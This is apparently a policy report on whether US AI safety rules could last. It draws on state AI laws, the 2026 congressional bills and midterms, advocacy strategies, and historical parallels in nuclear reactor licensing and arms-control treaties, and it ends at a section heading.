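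The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with votes from both parties that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no means of enforcement.

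In Colorado, who testified seems to have affected how the parties voted. Hearings in 2021 on AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, the police and other users were divided, and some Republicans voted for a fairly strict law. The remaining trigger for party conflict is the policy area to which legislators attach a new issue. It helped that the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, because a bill about policing alone would probably have revived an old party quarrel.

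Four laws are too few to tell these explanations apart, and because all four passed, they cannot show how often party conflict kills a bill. None of them dealt with catastrophic risk. In 2026, some of the triggers for party conflict are present for frontier AI and others are not. Losing control of an AI system is a new problem that the parties have not spent decades fighting over. But licensing and compulsory audits are the kind of formal regulation that divided the legislators in 2021, and developers now coordinate their lobbying more.

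Jacobson and colleagues also warn that support from both parties may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule to avoid a stricter one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards the stricter one. The near-unanimous votes for frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois could hide such a disagreement, which would become visible when somebody proposed a stricter rule.

### Why agreement among voters is not enough

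Most voters in both parties want rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer such rules. A Pew Research Center survey later that year found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

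The agreement appears to have held in 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. Even if Republicans made up 30% of the sample and the other 9% were all Republicans, 70% of Republicans would have wanted guardrails.

Such polls measure support for an aim, but legislators have to choose a method. "Guardrails" could mean a published safety plan or a ban on training larger models, and people who support guardrails may disagree strongly about which they want. Similarly, 96% of the state legislators supported the "careful management" of AI, but they split by party over formal regulation.

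Voters may also care too little about the issue for their agreement to matter. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide people's votes in the midterms, outside some local races and ballot measures. A senator risks very little by ignoring 91% of the public on a question that few of them vote on, but may risk a good deal by angering a president popular with primary voters or an industry with money to spend.

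Party leaders can also stop a bill that most members would support, because they decide what reaches the floor. In September, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He also signalled that the House would take no action on AI before a recess that lasted beyond the election, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

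Gun control is a well-known example of the same gap. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate amendment to extend the checks got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in 2022, after two mass shootings. Solender lists it among several laws that passed with votes from both parties after crises.

### The bills of autumn 2026

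In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. Within a week, members of Congress started new bipartisan efforts on AI and revived older bills.

| Proposal | Main backers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican and one Democratic senator | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
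| Senate talks | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat); Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) | No published text |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) in the House | Public safety frameworks from large developers, with limits on state laws |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) in the House | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and federal power to order shutdowns |
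| Sanders–Casar bill | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new department writes safety rules |

The bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal shows that strict rules can attract a Republican sponsor. As introduced in 2025, it would bar companies from deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

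The Senate talks had the most powerful participants, since Thune led the Republican majority and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described senators debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

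Less than three weeks after Gold's report, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

Sanders and Casar went much further. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would require developers to submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, and to get its approval before releasing a model publicly. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Current models have deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, might cover products already on sale. The Alliance for Secure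 AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China to end the AI race, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

Democrats disagree about how to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split in June between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, who had not joined the Senate talks, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These divisions make it harder to pass a law, but they also mean Republicans don't yet have a single Democratic position to oppose.

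Anthropic also circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Newsweek reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, plans to argue for strong guardrails at state and federal level. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, objected that technology executives end up writing the laws that regulate them. This suspicion exists in both parties and could hurt a good bill if a developer is seen to be behind it.

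Moran and two House Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are now launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus for people who want a middle course. It is the first caucus in Congress to focus on safety and security risks from advanced AI. A caucus cannot advance a bill, but it gives Republicans a way to support AI safety without joining Sanders. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy. Such a committee would have more formal standing than a caucus.

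### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. At least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed party, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next morning, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House.

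With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. But Donald Trump would still have his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even on Hashim's figures Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

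Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat will make Republican senators more willing to defy Trump, which would help Democrats find the extra votes. He thinks Trump might even sign the bill, because Trump hates losing and may remove the advisers who gave him bad advice, and because AI companies will soften their opposition. The technology journalist Casey Newton is more cautious, and compares AI with social media, which Congress argued about for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation (summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026).

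Hashim is probably right that legislation has become more likely, though his timetable looks optimistic. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but two weeks later he signed a safety accord with the largest developers, so his statements are a poor guide to what he will sign. Funding and a legal basis for CAISI, or some form of compulsory testing, seem achievable because Republicans already sponsor bills for them. A pause or a ban on superintelligence does not seem achievable, because it would need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes.

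A majority can do some things without the president. It can hold up nominees. Controlling committees also gives it the power to issue subpoenas (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). A committee could demand the test results that CAISI no longer publishes, though the White House might refuse to hand over classified ones. Congress could also raise CAISI's budget in a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

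Passing a law does not ensure that it will last. Hashim's projection leaves 44 Republican senators, and if a bill passed with the support of only four of them, the other forty would see it as a Democratic law. The 2018 export-control statute, by contrast, passed the Senate by 87 votes to 10. Trump's signature would help a law last, because Republicans find it harder to campaign against something their own president signed. Needing his signature might therefore make a 2027 law weaker, but also more durable, than one that Democrats passed after 2028 with a president of their own.

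### How advocates should use the opening

AI safety advocates disagree about how to win lasting support. The most cautious approach is to insist on sponsors from both parties. This keeps an issue from becoming identified with one party early, and the lopsided votes in Illinois and New York suggest that it can work. In Congress, it has produced bills but no safety statute. Hawley–Blumenthal, Lieu–Moran and the FRONTIER Act all have a sponsor from each party, but Roll Call found in September that none had enough support to advance. A Republican sponsor may have no other Republican support, so the number of Republicans who would vote to keep a law is a better measure of lasting support.

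Another approach is to pass small measures without drawing public attention. Freitas-Groff found that policies with less news coverage last somewhat longer, and the Illinois interview law of 2019 cleared its House committee with no debate and no witnesses. But low attention also helps lobbyists. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. The removal of the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia campaigned against it fits that pattern. It is also too late to keep frontier AI out of public attention, though the approach may still work for technical matters such as a testing centre's budget.

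Some advocates would do the opposite, raising public alarm and accepting a party fight if one follows. In September, public warnings led to more activity in Congress in a week than in the previous months, but Trump called the danger a hoax within days and the Senate talks soon stalled. The party more willing to regulate then did well in the midterms, although voters were also thinking about high prices and the conflict with Iran. Public alarm seems to create a chance to legislate, but it also gives each party a reason to take a side. If a law then passes as one party's victory, the other may try to repeal it.

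Existing safety groups have raised alarm while building a broad alliance. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter asking the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In *The Flood*, Leicht objects that such an alliance is good at blocking bills but agrees on little else. When Trahan and Obernolte offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws, ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worries that other politicians will conclude it is safer to avoid the subject.

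The alliance chose to wait because it expected a better deal, and that looks more likely after the midterms than it did in June. Waiting still leaves the country without binding federal safety rules.

Leicht prefers separate advocates in each political camp, with their own funding and arguments. A Republican who distrusts the Democratic establishment might listen to a national security group, while a left-wing populist would not want help from anyone tied to an AI company. If one group became politically toxic, the others could continue their work.

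Leicht's main evidence is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a network of super PACs connected to ARI, supported Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of super PACs, opposed him. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and Leicht puts the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start.

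One primary in a safe Democratic seat is not enough to show that such spending is useless. Leicht makes a better point about its side effects: when AI money turns a race into a fight about AI, congressional leaders advise their members not to take a position. The November results are also inconclusive. Hashim reports that safety PACs won big and that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, but in a Democratic landslide a group's record depends largely on which party's candidates it backed.

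Leicht's approach fits the polarisation research best, since the Idaho bill passed only after its sponsor described the problem in terms his opponents could accept. But much of the money would come from employees of the AI companies, and opponents who traced it could present the separate groups as one network. The groups may also promote separate bills, when Congress already has several and has not united behind any of them. Leicht also thinks a credible group needs a track record, respected senior staff and tested messages, which will be hard to assemble before the 2028 presidential primaries.

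## Nuclear power licensing in the United States

No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model, so evidence on how long licensing can last has to come from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear power has the longest record. Since 1954, American companies have needed a federal licence to build or run a reactor. The presidency has changed parties ten times since then, and the requirement is still law. But the agency that issues the licences has lost much of its independence from the president since 2025.

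### From monopoly to licences

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. The act made nuclear technology a government monopoly run by a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five civilian members. Control over the commissioners was in dispute from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which includes a history of nuclear oversight, says President Harry Truman first backed a War Department bill but privately dropped it because it gave the military too much power and severely limited his power to dismiss commissioners.

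The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly and let private companies own reactors if they got a licence from the AEC. The House passed it by only 231 to 154, partly because many Democrats wanted public bodies to play a larger part in nuclear power. They did not object to licensing itself, so they had no reason to abolish it later. A law's survival may depend as much on what its opponents object to as on the size of the vote.

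According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *History*, the 1954 act gave the AEC the jobs of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The two jobs often conflicted, because each new safety requirement made reactors more expensive for the utilities the AEC was trying to attract. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to the new NRC. Another agency, now part of the Energy Department, took over promotion and weapons. Reactor owners needed a licence before and after the change. CAISI would face a similar conflict if it became a licensing body, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business.

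### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. The committee had nine members from each chamber of Congress, and no party could hold more than five of the nine. When control of Congress changed hands, only one of each chamber's nine seats on the committee had to change party. Members could serve without giving up other committee posts, and many stayed for years.

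The committee handled all nuclear legislation and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send bills to the floor. It usually sent the House and Senate identical bills. Between 1958 and 1977, the two chambers needed a formal conference to settle their differences on only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills.

The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He learned this only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee also had a form of legislative veto. From 1951, for example, the AEC had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, which gave the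 committee time to stop it.

The powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was made up of people who wanted more nuclear technology, and they pressed a cautious Atomic Energy Commission to expand faster. Other members of Congress could not see the secret information they needed to challenge the committee. In the 1970s, as worries about safety and waste grew, other committees took over parts of its work, and the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished it in August 1977. Jimmy Carter had become president that January, but the committee had been losing influence for several years, so his election explains little about why it was abolished.

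Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI committee would follow this model. Newsweek quotes her as saying that the country has experience putting "left and right limits" around a dangerous new technology. The duty to keep the committee informed is the part most worth copying, because it would give both parties access to the test results that CAISI no longer publishes. Congress could not copy the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983. Existing committees would also have to give up some of their jurisdiction. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission suggested the same model for overseeing intelligence, but the reforms Congress took up that autumn left it out.

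### Why the licence requirement has lasted

The 1954 act makes it illegal to run a reactor without a licence, which gives the act some protection against being weakened by neglect. Companies can ignore a reporting rule that officials neglect, but they can't legally build new reactors without a working licensing system. A president who wants more reactors therefore has to keep the licensing agency working and change how it makes decisions.

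Congress also limited how quickly a new president can change the NRC's leadership. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each June, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A new president can name the chair at once, but needs almost two and a half years to appoint a majority if every commissioner serves a full term. The commissioners depend on a technical staff, which numbered somewhat under 3,000 at the start of 2025 and includes inspectors based at every plant.

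The industry pays nearly all the NRC's costs, through hourly charges for reviewing applications and annual fees. Closing the agency would therefore save taxpayers very little. Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend.

Reactor owners get legal protections in return for accepting regulation. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they owe after an accident. Each owner buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds it, all the owners pay into a shared fund, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for another 40 years. Federal licensing also protects owners from state safety rules. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, although a state can refuse a reactor on economic grounds.

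A first licence lasts up to 40 years, so utilities have billions of dollars invested in plants that meet the existing rules. They often want the rules to be cheaper and faster to comply with, but rarely want to abolish them. One country's history cannot show which of these supports matters most. Since 2025, however, the Trump administration has directly tested one of them, the commissioners' independence.

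### The 2025 order and the dismissal

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can collect, which had protected its budget. Trump also ordered staff cuts, a smaller role for the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and a revision of all the NRC's regulations within 18 months.

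Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, and Biden later made him chairman. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the White House gave Hanson no such reason.

The agency has since carried out much of the order. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds. Patel (2026) describes another, which is 553 pages long, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Using a phrase from Trump's order, the NRC announced in November that the safety committee would concentrate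 on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

Some of this has bipartisan support. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which Biden signed and which directs the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's order quotes the act. The first major change to reactor rules finalized under the order looks fairly modest. It lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation", while arguing that rising demand for power requires faster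 decisions (Acharya 2026).

The staffing figures are more worrying. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The agency's staff shrank by around 15% while its workload grew. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations GAO made a year earlier. One of GAO's concerns is whether the NRC has enough knowledgeable staff to review licences. Fixed deadlines and fewer experts could force reviewers to check less. It is too early to tell whether safety has suffered, since serious reactor accidents are rare even under poor regulation.

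### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of independence

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in Trump v. Slaughter that presidents can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a 1935 decision that had protected independent agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president. Under this reasoning, an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or takes them to court.

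The NRC writes binding rules and decides licensing cases, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection as well. The Court decided only the case before it, and a future commissioner could still sue. But in her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under presidential control (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

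A president still needs the Senate to confirm replacements. The NRC needs at least three members present to act, so senators could block changes to its rules by refusing to fill empty seats. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority for agency decisions. On a five-member commission with at most three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party. The law would have to specify four votes, not four fifths of those present, because otherwise the president could dismiss the other party's members and let the remaining three decide. A four-vote rule would also make it harder to tighten safety requirements after an accident.

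These procedures can delay a new president's policy, but they are unlikely to stop a determined president. An AI safety plan that relies on "an independent agency like the NRC" relies on a kind of agency that has largely disappeared. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given such agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The sponsors of an AI licensing bill know that presidents would control the agency, so they could write the most important limits into the statute, though only Congress could then update those limits.

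### Did licensing stifle reactor building?

Trump's order also makes the main case against the NRC. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those authorized since then, only two have entered commercial operation. Critics say that hourly fees reward long reviews, and that the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" has no natural stopping point. The order also notes that other energy sources carry risks. This objection is serious because pollution from coal kills people every year, so a rule that blocks a reactor to prevent a tiny radiation risk can cause deaths.

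The usual reply is that utilities stopped ordering reactors for economic reasons. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Companies finished two in Georgia, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. They abandoned two others half-built in South Carolina and never started building the remaining ten.

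Regulation clearly raised costs, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but it cannot be the main reason companies with licences did not build. The complaint about regulation never led to repeal, but it helped produce the 2024 law and gave Trump's order a respectable argument. An AI licensing agency that approved very few models would face the same complaint from much richer companies, probably within months.

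### Reactors and AI models

Fewer than a hundred commercial reactors operate in the United States. Each occupies a large, fixed site and takes years to build, so inspectors can monitor its construction. An AI model is easier to hide, since a company can train one and use it internally without outsiders noticing, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. An 18-month review is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model would be out of date before the review ended. Large data centres are more like reactors, so the nuclear example is more useful for compute governance than for licensing individual models.

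Reactor licensing was also easier to introduce than AI licensing would be. Private companies could not own reactors before 1954, so the licence let them enter a new business. AI developers already sell their models without a licence, so a licensing law would restrict what they can do now. Congress could offer them something in exchange, such as the protection from state rules and the limit on liability that reactor owners have. That might give developers a reason to defend the system under later governments, but a cap on liability would also weaken their financial incentive to prevent accidents.

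## Nuclear arms treaties and the halt to nuclear testing

A licence binds companies inside one country, but a limit on a weapon usually has to bind rival governments too. The United States has agreed to many such limits on nuclear arms. Four of the best-known agreements have ended, three of them treaties that the Senate approved and the fourth an unratified deal with Iran. But the American halt to nuclear testing has lasted since 1992, although no treaty in force requires it.

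| Measure | Legal form | Senate vote | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, limiting defences against long-range missiles | Treaty | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | US withdrew |
| INF Treaty, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Treaty (signed 1987) | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START, limiting deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Treaty | 71–26 | 2011–2026 | Expired |
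| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | No vote to approve; 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it | Agreed 2015 | US left in 2018 |
| Halt to US nuclear tests | 1992 law, later only presidential policy | Test ban treaty failed, 48–51 | Since 1992 | Still in place |

### Why the four agreements ended

The Iran deal is the clearest case of an election ending an agreement. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted inspections, and in return the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

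Joe Biden tried to rejoin the Iran nuclear deal in 2021. By then Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limit, and that summer a more hard-line president took office there. Iran's negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later American president would leave again, which Biden could not give, and the talks failed. A domestic policy usually benefits when the party that made it returns to power, but an international agreement may still not be revived, because the other side must also want to restore it.

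An election also ended the ABM Treaty, though American strategy had been shifting for years. The treaty rested on the idea that if neither superpower could shoot down the other's missiles, neither would need to build more. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and many in Washington worried more about a missile from North Korea. Bill Clinton had shared some of that worry but tried to amend the treaty with Russia's consent. George W. Bush, who won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later.

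Russia's conduct mattered more for the INF Treaty. In 2014, Barack Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The administration stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, with NATO's support. Some of his advisers also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type. A Democratic president might have stayed in longer, but any president would have found it hard to defend a treaty that the other side was breaking.

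New START has run out. It had a ten-year term and allowed a single five-year extension (Breaking Defense, 2026). An election had saved it in 2021, when Biden extended it two weeks after taking office and two days before it would have lapsed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps on weapons. Before the pandemic, the two sides had made eighteen inspection visits a year. Some people thought the treaty was already a "zombie" without these visits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

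In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for one more year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. American officials complained that the treaty did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the caps for as long as the United States did. The caps therefore outlasted the treaty, at least for a time, even though inspections had ended years earlier.

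Replacing the treaty would take skilled negotiators as well as a willing president. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the State Department and two other agencies that would have to work on a new agreement. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

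Between them, the four agreements went through twelve changes of party in the White House: four each for the ABM and INF treaties, three for New START and one for the Iran deal. Two of the twelve, or 17%, led fairly directly to an American exit. If we also blame the new president for the end of the INF Treaty and New START, the figure is 33%. Even 17% may be too high for arms agreements in general, because all four of these have ended, while others, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, are still in force. But 17% is far below the 90% we guessed earlier for a prominent AI order.

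### Did ratification protect the treaties?

The ratified treaties lasted 30, 31 and 15 years, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three. Larger datasets show a similar gap. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that, in any given year, treaties were less likely to drop off the government's list of agreements in force than executive agreements, which skip the two-thirds vote in the Senate. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) disputes his view that this shows stronger commitment. The objection is fair, since governments make some agreements short on purpose. New START, for example, lasted 15 years, the longest its terms allowed.

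Ratification did not make these treaties legally harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking Congress, and a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the withdrawal by 32 members of the House. Trump also left the INF Treaty without asking Congress.

The Senate votes in the table suggest a better explanation, which is that the Iran deal went unratified and ended early because one party opposed it from the start. Every Republican senator was against the deal, so Obama could not get 67 votes, and the same opposition later gave Trump a reason to leave. A treaty that passes by 88 to 2 already has the support of both parties, and would probably have had it under any legal form.

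The deal was also easy to end by neglect. Congress had left its sanctions laws in place, so the president had to keep signing waivers, some of them every few months. Trump signed them for a year and then stopped. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, stayed in force if a president did nothing. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies often last because nobody gets round to changing them, which helps only if the policy continues when nobody acts. Unlike the ABM Treaty, New START could by the end lapse through inaction, and Trump could end it by doing nothing.

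Russia's ability to answer an American withdrawal by building more missiles aimed at the United States also protected the treaties. Iran's possible responses were slower and weaker. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but the testing halt shows that a limit can last for decades without ratification.

### A testing halt without a treaty

The most recent American nuclear test took place in Nevada on September 23, 1992. Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a nine-month halt to nuclear testing. After the halt, the law allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996 and then banned testing unless another country tested. Bush disliked the restriction, but the bill also contained money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

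Clinton never used the 15 tests. In September 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which bars all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. Thirty years later it is still not in force, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, nearly along party lines. Opponents doubted that the weapons laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without testing, or that anyone could detect small foreign tests. Senate approval alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because 44 named countries have to ratify it, including China, India and North Korea.

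The legal ban on American testing had also ended by the time of that vote, because India's tests in May 1998 lifted it under the terms of the 1992 law. Clinton's signature may still create a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but a president could end that duty by announcing that the United States will not join. The halt has therefore depended mainly on presidential policy, yet it has lasted through six changes of the president's party since 1992.

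The halt to nuclear testing has probably lasted mainly because the laboratories learned to check ageing warheads with supercomputer simulations, powerful lasers and "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Their directors tell the government every year whether they need a nuclear test, and so far they have not asked for one. This work costs billions of dollars a year, which gives the laboratories a reason to support the halt. If they had lost both their tests and their budgets in 1992, they would have been natural allies for any president who wanted to resume testing.

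The halt also suits the United States because it had already conducted more than a thousand tests, compared with China's roughly 45. The experts in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. Russia and China have mostly refrained from testing too, apart from disputed accusations of very small tests. If either had openly tested a large weapon, an American president would have found it much harder to keep to the halt.

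Resuming nuclear testing would also be slow and unpopular. A fully instrumented underground test would take an estimated two to three years to prepare, so a president would have to decide early in a term and maintain the funding. Nevada politicians of both parties oppose new tests in the state.

A nuclear test mainly produces information about a weapon, and the laboratories found another way to get that information. This is the most important reason the halt to testing has lasted, and it would not apply to an AI pause, because training produces the model the developer wants to sell, which no simulation can replace.

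### The 2025 announcement

On October 30, 2025, Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people feared a return to explosive testing, and others thought he meant missile tests. Statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

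No nuclear test has followed. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, set off an explosion in a Nevada tunnel, but it used chemical explosives. The purpose, according to NNSA (2026), was to improve detection of "decoupled" nuclear tests. In a decoupled test, the device explodes inside a large chamber rather than tightly against the rock, as in an ordinary underground test. The chamber muffles the shock wave that reaches distant sensors, so a big explosion looks small. American officials say that China carried out such a test in June 2020.

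This accusation could undermine the halt, because testing "on an equal basis" would then mean resuming tests. So far the administration has preferred to talk. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration was also pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. The supports for the halt seem to be working, but they have been tested for only thirteen months.

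### What exit clauses do

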